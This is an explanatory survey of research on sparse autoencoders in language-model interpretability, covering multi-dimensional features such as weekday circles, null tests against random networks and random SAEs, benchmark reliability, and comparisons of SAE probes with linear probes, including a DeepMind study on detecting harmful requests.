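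The second assumption could fail even if the first is true. Smith gives the example of a counter in a program that repeats a step a fixed number of times. The counter has a definite job, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so a list of inputs for which it is high would explain little. Automated interpretation relies on such lists. Smith had seen a milder version of the problem in small Pythia models. Some latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural when the model processed a certain kind of sentence, but the texts that most strongly activated them suggested something narrower.

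Smith argued against the first assumption using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess player might store the rule for moving a knight and look it up, or might have a collection of habits that together produce legal knight moves, in which case there is no "knight rule" to find. Likewise, DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because of a deep search through possible continuations. The chosen move is explicit, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole.

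If only the weaker claim is true, SAEs can still find examples of worrying representations. But a list of features with no worrying entries would not show that a model is safe, because the model could pursue a goal without having a direction that represents it. Smith compares this to bacteria, which act in ways that spread their genes without representing that aim.

This argument shows that some of a language model's knowledge could be tacit, but not how much of it is. Engineers wrote AlphaZero's search procedure around a neural network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. A commenter also pointed out that existing techniques can't distinguish a model whose features aren't directions from one whose features are directions that people can't interpret. Smith replied that the strong linear hypothesis seems to predict that wide or well-tuned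 SAEs should converge on one set of features, and that this can be tested. SAEs can do so on artificial data built from separate directions, but in the experiments on language models, SAEs with different seeds and dictionary sizes converged only partially.

### Seven days on a circle

A second objection is that some features need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature with several dimensions as reducible if, after a rotation and a shift, it splits into simpler features that either vary independently, such as latitude and longitude, or never occur together, such as breeds of dog. Otherwise it is irreducible.

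Their best-known candidate is the week. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day $\alpha$ at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

Neighbouring days are then about 51.4 degrees apart, and adding two days is a turn of about 103 degrees, which is multiplication by the matrix

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} -0.22 & -0.97 \\ 0.97 & -0.22 \end{pmatrix}$$

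Monday, at (1, 0), moves to (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday. Saturday, at 257 degrees, moves to 360 degrees, which is Monday again. One matrix gives the right answer for all seven days, including those where the week starts over.

An SAE would tend to learn a separate latent for each day, because then only one has to be active at a time, while with a pair of axes both would usually have to be active. The active latent identifies the day but not its neighbours, so "two days later" has to be described as seven unrelated facts, one for each day. The seven latents' directions still lie around the circle in the order of the days, but someone reading the latents one by one won't see that order.

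Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping SAE latents with similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and looking at the shapes they formed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. In Mistral 7B, the days and months did too. They found few other shapes they could interpret and were unsure whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

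To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. They then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The circle therefore contains most of the information the model uses about the starting day, but the test doesn't show that the model adds days by rotating around the circle.

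Llama 3.1 8B, at least, seems to add months in another way. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report that it finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of an activation from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from the month question into a sum, it tended to output 14 or, oddly, 114. The circle for the answer appeared only several layers after the addition.

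So the 103-degree turn is the wrong account of how this model does calendar arithmetic, but the model still uses multi-dimensional features. It represents the sum on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and small groups of neurons combine to produce the right angle on each. A list of independent one-directional features would also miss this. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not work out how it converts the sum back into a month.

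The points between days on the circle may also mean less than its shape suggests. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama 3.1 8B's early activations around the weekday circle in equal steps. Later activations changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states. In about 33,000 web excerpts ending in a weekday, the activations also formed seven clusters, once the researchers had removed the shift that each context gives to all seven days. If that is right, seven latents leave out the order of the days but don't miss any values between them. However, much of the pattern of sensitivity in the first experiment comes from words for weekdays, and a concept with only seven values is the kind most likely to look discrete.

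### Curves and subspaces

Quantities that vary smoothly are harder for an SAE to represent. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve in a small subspace, and individual latents each cover one stretch of the curve. Attention heads twist the curve, which lets the model estimate how much room is left, so the geometry here is part of the computation.

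In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, testing five SAE designs on concepts such as age, temperature, colour and year. A manifold here is a curve or curved surface on which the activations for a concept lie. The SAEs spread each curve over many overlapping latents, whereas ideally the same few latents would span the small subspace containing the curve and be active at every point on it. For years, some latents responded to the decade and others to the last digit, becoming active once every ten years.

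This could explain some of the stability problems. There are many equally good ways to divide a curve into pieces, so two training runs can differ without either being wrong, much as Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs found different directions in the same plane. It could also explain why steering with one latent often works badly, since a step along a straight line soon leaves the curve. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that many negative results come from reading latents one at a time. They recovered some curves by grouping latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, but they describe this as a workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

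Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, modify the SAE by replacing single latents with small groups of directions. Their method, SASA, limits the number of active groups, but an active group can use all its directions, so one group can represent a whole circle. They prove that if an ordinary SAE may use only one latent at a time for a circle, the number of latents must grow at least in inverse proportion to the permitted error. The proof assumes that the feature takes every value along some stretch of the circle. If Gupta and colleagues are right, this assumption fits temperature better than weekdays.

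On GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi compared 4,096 groups of six directions with standard SAEs that had the same total number of directions.

| Measure | SASA | Best standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption of first-letter features (full) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Absorption in families such as weekdays and colours (mean) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in telling which member of a family is present | 86.2% | 68.9% |
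| Prediction quality recovered | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Automated interpretation score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The third row is the most relevant to the geometry objection. For instance, a classifier given one group that responded to weekdays identified which weekday was present better than a classifier given up to six ordinary latents. The interpretation score may be lower because several related values are hard to describe in one sentence. SASA therefore answers the objection for features that fit in a small flat subspace, though its reconstruction is somewhat worse. It doesn't address Smith's worry about tacit knowledge.

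In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of linearity. They assume only that $X = g(Z)$, where $X$ is the observed data, $Z$ is a set of hidden variables and $g$ is an unknown smooth function that loses no information. In general, this assumption is not enough to recover every hidden variable. But they prove that, under some further technical conditions, one can separate the hidden variables that influence two parts of the data from those that influence only one. If the pattern of influences is varied enough, one can recover each variable individually.

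The method still uses sparsity, but it penalises the number of links between hidden and observed variables rather than the number of active latents. A hidden variable $Z_j$ is linked to an observed variable $X_i$ if the derivative $\partial X_i / \partial Z_j$ is ever nonzero. Zheng and colleagues added this penalty to existing image models and tested them on pictures with known factors such as colour and shape. On one dataset, it raised a standard score for separating the factors from 0.48 to 0.58, while penalising active latents left the score at 0.48.

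This answers the objection to linearity in principle, but Zheng and colleagues leave large language models to future work. Applying the theory to those models is also difficult because a smooth function that loses no information can't fit freely varying quantities into a smaller number of dimensions. The theory therefore doesn't cover superposition as researchers usually describe it.

### Features of the data or features of the model

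SASA and diverse dictionary learning both look for structure in a set of observations. Bushnaq and Chughtai (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argue that one layer's activations are the wrong place to look for it. Activations inherit patterns from the text that produced them, including many that the model doesn't use. The same activations are also compatible with many different computations in later layers. A dictionary trained on them alone may therefore contain "features of the activations" instead of "features of the model", the units that the model's computations use.

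One of their counterexamples is a small network that approximates $x^2$ with ten neurons. Three neurons are enough to show the problem. Suppose they compute ReLU($x$), ReLU($x - 1$) and ReLU($x - 2$), and the output is a weighted sum of the three.

| Input $x$ | Activations | Output with weights (1, 2, 2) | Output with weights (1, 6, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
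| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 | 27 |

On these inputs, the first set of weights gives $x^2$ and the second gives $x^3$. The activations are identical, so an SAE trained on them would learn the same dictionary for both networks. The first network uses the direction (1, 2, 2), but we can only tell this from its output weights. Those weights are easy to read in this example, but in a large model, thousands of such calculations may share the same neurons, and the unused directions could look meaningful because they respond to related inputs.

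Gupta and colleagues' experiments include a small example of this in a real model. Mentioning an early hour moves a weekday's activation slightly towards the previous day, and mentioning a late hour moves it towards the next. Engels and colleagues had interpreted similar shifts in Mistral 7B as evidence that the circle represents continuous time. But when Gupta and colleagues moved the activation halfway to a neighbouring day, Llama 3.1 8B's predicted time changed by about a minute. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore doesn't appear to use the regular shift around the circle to predict the time.

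In reply to Bushnaq and Chughtai, one commenter suggested intervening on a feature to see whether the output changes, which would expose patterns that don't affect the output. This is useful, but it can't easily distinguish a feature the model uses from a direction close to it. Another commenter noted that gradients, which measure how the output responds to each activation, can recover the right direction in the $x^2$ example. This works, but it relies on information from beyond the layer, which Bushnaq and Chughtai already recommend using.

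In a third reply, a commenter questioned whether the mismatch matters. If a model represents "red" and "square" separately and an SAE finds "red square", people still learn something true about what the model represents, and they can trace the effects from there. One of the two authors answered that the raw neurons also contain all of the information, and that the purpose of a decomposition is to find which units the later computation uses. The commenter's point holds if the goal is to know what information is present at a layer, but it is weaker if the goal is to reconstruct an algorithm. The same author conceded to another critic that their argument was not conclusive, which is why the title says "may be".

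In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) make a related criticism in mathematical form, arguing that the SAE objective ignores the computations that produce an activation and those that use it. They instead fit a linear approximation to how a model's state changes from layer to layer. They prove that, under certain assumptions, researchers can estimate the eigenvalues of this approximation reliably, whatever coordinates they choose. But the associated directions were worse than ordinary principal components at predicting the effect of ablations on sentences like the Alice and Bob example, so structure that researchers can recover reliably may still be hard to interpret.

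Bushnaq and Chughtai suggested using information from several layers, as transcoders do, or decomposing the weights directly. They doubted that the basic form of any method public at the time could handle all their counterexamples. A commenter added that weights are not enough either, because someone who knew every weight of a classifier that separates A from B still couldn't tell whether it was safe without knowing what A and B were.

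## Would random networks or random features score as well?

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how accurately it reconstructs activations, how well a language model can describe its latents, and how well those latents work as classifiers. If a dictionary can pick up patterns from the text alone, as Bushnaq and Chughtai argue, an SAE could score well on these measures without finding anything the model learned. Researchers can check for this with a null test, applying the same method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the scores are just as high, a high score on a trained model isn't evidence that the method has detected learning.

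The best-known example comes from brain imaging. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes an MRI scan of a dead salmon that was shown photographs of people in social situations and asked what they were feeling. A brain scan is divided into small volumes called voxels, and the software tests each one separately for activity related to the task. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so a false-positive rate of one in a thousand produces about 130 "active" voxels by chance. The uncorrected analysis found a cluster of them in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. Both disappeared when the researchers applied a standard correction for the number of tests, a step that about a quarter of the comparable 2008 studies in the journal *NeuroImage* had not reported. The result showed that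 an uncorrected analysis can find apparent brain activity in a dead fish, but not that brain scans are useless.

### SAEs on untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each trained model and on three versions without learned layers. In the first, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. The third was the model before any training. As a control that should score poorly, they also fed the trained model fresh noise for every token, so a word never had the same vector twice.

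For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen latents. It then used each description to judge whether the latent was active on the marked tokens in a passage. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar. The random versions of the smallest models did worse, which fits an earlier check by Bricken and colleagues, who found a clear gap on their one-layer model.

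It may seem odd that a random network has any structure to find, but some of it comes from the text. Suppose that the vectors entering a layer are sums of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ is a list of strengths that are mostly zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The sparse list $z$ is unchanged even though the directions are different, so an SAE could still recover it. Real layers also contain nonlinear functions. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear layers could preserve this structure or even make it sparser, but they left open which effect matters more in transformers.

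The latents in the random and trained networks differed more than their scores did. In the random networks, one latent was active on "trainers" and another on "tasks". To measure how widely a latent's activity was spread across tokens, the researchers calculated its entropy, $-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$, where $p_t$ is the share of the activity that fell on each distinct token $t$. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

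When the paper first appeared, other interpretability researchers replied that much of the result comes from random networks having simple latents, since a latent that is active on one token is the easiest kind to describe and therefore scores well. The entropy measurements support this reply. An earlier experiment on chess also supports it, because useful chess concepts such as a knight fork don't correspond to single tokens, and SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

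Heap and colleagues' narrow point about the metrics still holds after the reply. A high average interpretation score could come from a dictionary of single words, so it doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model computes. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Their first title was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and they later changed it to one that faults the metrics.

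### Other weaknesses of the scores

An automated interpretation score depends on the description as well as the latent. One latent in a random network was active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "Dovlatov" and "superlativeness", but Llama described it as responding to nouns and adjectives "found in various contexts". Anyone using that description to predict the latent's activity would do badly, so the latent would get a low score even though its pattern is simple. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, therefore proposes tests that skip the description and check whether one can tell a latent's active examples from its inactive ones.

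A score can also be too high. If the inactive examples are random text, they will rarely resemble the active ones, so even a vague description may be enough to tell them apart.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks. The automated interpretation score was repeatable, averaging 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004 over five runs on the same Gemma Scope SAE. But Chanin couldn't check whether the score tracks the quality of an SAE. That requires data whose true features are known, and such data is artificial and contains no text to describe.

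Two of the other tests had a more obvious problem when Chanin removed 500 latents at a time. Scores on both fell as the SAE trained, as if training had made it worse. One test trains a classifier on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, then removes the latents most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The other removes the latents tied to one category and checks that classifiers for related categories still work. The most reliable test used small sets of latents as classifiers on 113 datasets, up from five in the older version, but even this test was poor at distinguishing similar SAEs.

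### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** every latent has a random direction that training cannot change, so only the detectors learn.
- **Frozen encoder:** the detectors are random, and training adjusts only their thresholds and the latents' directions.
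- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.

They compared these baselines with normally trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. (BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch, not the number for each token.) Most of the tests used Gemma 2 2B, and some used Llama 3 8B.

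The baselines scored close to the trained SAE on the main tests. On automated interpretation, they scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the SAE. On sparse probing, where a classifier sees only the best latent for a concept, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the SAE and 0.50 for guessing. On causal editing, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the SAE. A typical edit is meant to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it leaves everything else alone.

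No single baseline achieved all of these scores, however. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 latents active at a time:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

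The probing result is the most damaging for the usual metrics, because even random detectors reached 0.638. The test picks the best of 73,728 latents, and with that many, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. The salmon study had a similar problem, since its software made so many comparisons that some were bound to succeed.

The causal editing result is weaker than it looks. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it leaves everything else intact but fails to make the intended change. Compared with that score, the frozen decoder achieved very little. The fully trained SAE scored only 0.512 at layer 19, so matching it there is weak evidence that a baseline can edit effectively.

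The soft-frozen decoder did match the trained SAE at layer 12. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has essentially no chance of starting within the permitted distance of any particular feature, so they conclude that this SAE can't contain the model's features. But a direction can learn a lot while staying within the limit. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a latent can combine 0.8 of its random starting direction with 0.6 of a perpendicular feature direction, which gives it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The detectors are also free to learn, so the soft-frozen SAE is better described as a constrained SAE than a random one.

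The handicap lowers most of the scores less than it should. When the researchers tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the variance explained fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but probing accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681. So these tests are not very sensitive to whether a latent points in the right direction.

Over three training runs per design, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The frozen encoder was also much harder to interpret, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

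### Artificial data with known features

A language model's true features are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations. They packed 3,200 random feature directions into 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features present in each activation. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the number of features in the data and the average number present. The researchers counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

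When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 out of 3,200, although it explained about two thirds of the variance, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly. When some features were much rarer than others, as is probably the case in language models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

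So an SAE can reconstruct well without the right features even when its L0 is correct. The exact percentages may not carry over to language models, because the data packs 20 active features into only 100 dimensions and the features occur independently of one another. TopK's advantage also disappeared on real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found the same gap between reconstructing the data and learning the correct features in more realistic artificial data, where features are correlated and some occur only when a more general one is present. One SAE design with a more powerful encoder reconstructed the data better by exploiting the overlap between feature directions, without learning the true features.

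### Bad SAEs or bad metrics?

These experiments probably show that the usual metrics can't detect whether SAEs learn anything, not that SAEs learn nothing. Trained networks have latents that random networks lack, and trained SAEs reconstruct activations better than any of the frozen ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also found latents that recur in nearly every training run, which suggests that trained dictionaries aren't close to random, because independently chosen random directions would almost never match that closely. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

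The second conclusion is still a serious problem, because researchers have used these metrics to argue that SAEs find a model's features and to choose between SAE designs. If a partly random dictionary scores nearly as well as a fully trained one, a small improvement in a score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features or that one design is better than another. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three frozen baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each metric.

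### Explanations as statistical estimates

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose extending this practice to the whole field. They treat an explanation as an estimate, like the measured effect of a drug. They argue that researchers should state what they want to explain, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error, then report their uncertainty and test the result against specific alternatives.

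The simplest alternative is a randomised network. Apply the method to the real network to get a score $T$, then to $B$ randomised copies to get scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}$$

If none of 100 random copies scores as high as the real network, $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. Méloux and colleagues ran this test with linear probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The test measures what the trained layers add, so layers that fail it may still contain the information. Much of it is already present in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

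A null test can't always single out one explanation, because several incompatible ones may all beat the random copies. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Removing B leaves the output unchanged, which suggests that the output depends only on A, but removing A instead gives equally strong evidence that it depends only on B. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out "only B", and doing the same to B rules out "only A". In a large network, researchers often don't know which experiment would separate the candidates. In that case, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting every explanation that fits, not just the one that the method returned.

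They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. They also sympathise with researchers who prefer to judge an explanation by its usefulness on a practical task, but they point out that such a test also needs a comparison and an estimate of uncertainty.

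## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

SAEs can easily do well on the usual metrics, so practical tasks are a more convincing test. By early 2025, several groups were testing SAEs on tasks where they could measure success without judging interpretability, such as flagging harmful requests or making a model write about a chosen subject. If latents are good units for describing a model, they should make at least some of these tasks easier.

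Such a test means little without a baseline, a simpler method that does the same job. A classifier built on SAE latents might be right 90% of the time and still be pointless if an ordinary linear probe trained on the same examples is right 95%. The baseline also has to be strong. Several early successes for SAEs disappeared when researchers put more effort into the simpler methods.

### Reconstruction and task performance

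In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether the SAEs that reconstruct best also do best on other measures. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M and ran eight tests on them. They note that good reconstruction can't be enough by itself, because an SAE with unlimited latents could give every activation its own latent. It could then reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 but explain nothing.

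The SAE designs ranked differently on reconstruction than on other tests. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed Gemma's activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but came first on five of the eight tests. The original ReLU design reconstructed worst, yet with more than 200 latents active at a time it produced the best single-latent classifiers. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated interpretation scores, but in most designs they also increased absorption and made it harder to remove a bias from a classifier by deleting a few latents.

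Matryoshka SAEs won five tests, but Chanin's later audit found that scores on two of them fell as SAEs trained. On artificial data, one of those two tests ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. The other three wins, on absorption, causal editing and sparse probing, are more trustworthy. Chanin also found that SAEBench's tests rank very different SAEs in broadly the same order, but that their rankings of similar SAEs are almost independent. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that reconstruction is an incomplete guide to SAE quality than that one design is slightly better than another.

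SAEBench also shows how much the baseline matters. In its sparse probing test, every SAE easily beat classifiers that used the same number of individual residual-stream coordinates. This is a weak baseline because those coordinates have no special meaning, and a linear probe can use all of them at once. On several of the benchmark's other tasks, simpler methods beat SAEs.

### Classifiers for 113 datasets

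Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAEs with stronger baselines. They chose classification because it has practical uses, such as detecting dangerous requests, and because SAEs could plausibly help when training examples are few or faulty. A probe on raw activations has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can learn accidental patterns from such data. Restricting the probe to a few meaningful SAE latents gives it fewer ways to do so.

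The researchers collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a piece of text. The questions ranged from simple ones, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each dataset, they recorded Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of every text and passed it through a Gemma Scope SAE. They picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, then trained a logistic regression on those latents. The baselines applied five methods to the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after compressing the activations, a nearest-neighbour method, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

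The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random "yes" example higher than a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. With 113 datasets and many SAEs, some SAE probes would probably win by luck, so the researchers imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. They picked the method with the best AUC on a separate validation set and recorded its AUC on the test set. They did this once with only the baselines available and once with SAE probes added, and the difference measures how much adding SAE probes helps. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach.

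Adding SAE probes to the options can lower test performance, because the procedure picks the probe with the best validation score. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation set and logistic regression scores 0.90, but on the test set they score 0.87 and 0.89. The procedure picks the SAE probe, and the test score is 0.02 lower than it would have been with logistic regression. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

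The researchers had expected this result with good data, so they also made the task harder in four ways:

| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain from adding SAEs |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No meaningful gain from adding SAEs |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
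| Distribution shift | Test texts altered, for example by translation | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data doesn't resemble the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In some conditions, the procedure selected SAE probes for as many as 40 datasets, so they didn't fail merely because they weren't selected. Their advantage on the validation set didn't carry over to the test set.

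A latent that works in one language can fail in another. On the "living room" dataset, a single latent identified the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all, though its description, "mentions of living rooms", gave no reason to expect this. By contrast, the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet worked across languages.

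### Gains that disappeared

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one biology-related dataset. Their probes used each latent's maximum activity over the whole text, so they could pick up evidence that appeared early and had faded by the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used maximum activity on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

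But the baselines were still looking only at the last token. Anthropic had given its baseline the maximum of each raw coordinate, which works poorly because, again, the coordinates aren't meaningful individually. A better baseline learns which tokens to attend to. If $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, its score for the text is

$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

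where $v$ is the direction that detects the property and $q$ determines how much weight each token gets. Training learns both. With this baseline available, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent gain from reading the whole text had come from denying the baseline the same information.

The researchers had a similar result when they used SAEs to find faults in datasets. In one dataset of texts labelled as written by a person or by ChatGPT, a latent that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. This led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They later found the same flaw without an SAE, by running the logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and seeing that punctuation activated it most.

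In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent's predictions repeatedly differed from the labels and were often correct when they did. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression also revealed the labelling errors. But the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, perhaps because a classifier with only one input can't easily learn the labellers' mistakes. The two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the latent must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled ones.

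Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 throughout because the baselines did best there, which biases the experiments against SAEs. If the model represents some concept cleanly only at another layer, a dense probe, which uses the whole activation, can still combine many weak clues at layer 20, while a probe on 16 latents has fewer to combine. The researchers acknowledge that even a perfect dictionary might give only a mild advantage in classification. They call their study one data point about SAEs and don't reject the approach as a whole.

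### Harmful requests in disguise

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, published results on a task more closely related to safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs will eventually support ambitious goals such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already let researchers do something new. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested the probes on kinds of request that were not in the training data.

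The training set had about 4,000 prompts, a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to make a model comply when it should refuse. Other prompts contained harmful text but had a harmless purpose, such as counting the words in the text. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals. A probe that had learned only the style of the training jailbreaks would do badly on these test prompts.

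A dense linear probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and classified new prompts of the same kind almost perfectly, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe on a few meaningful latents should have been less likely to pick up superficial patterns.

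Gemma Scope's SAEs may have trailed the dense probe because they had not been trained on the chat model's own replies. The team trained new SAEs on conversations and also fine-tuned the existing ones on them. Both helped by a similar amount, but fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe.

To find out whether the SAE had lost the necessary information or only spread it over too many latents, the team trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction. Compared with a probe on the original activations, it scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. For the SAEs with chat training, the drop on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039. So some of the information the dense probe uses on unfamiliar prompts is in the reconstruction error, and no choice of latents can recover it.

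The team isn't sure what else went wrong. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE would need many latents for it. Or the model may have suitable concepts that the SAE learned badly or missed. The superficial patterns may also have had latents as clear as those for the useful ones, so that limiting the number of latents gave no protection against them.

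SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data, a benefit that the final scores don't reflect. Early on, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this before training the probes reported above, so the dense probe benefited too. Kantamneni and colleagues' experience suggests that simpler methods might also have found the flaw.

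### DeepMind's decision

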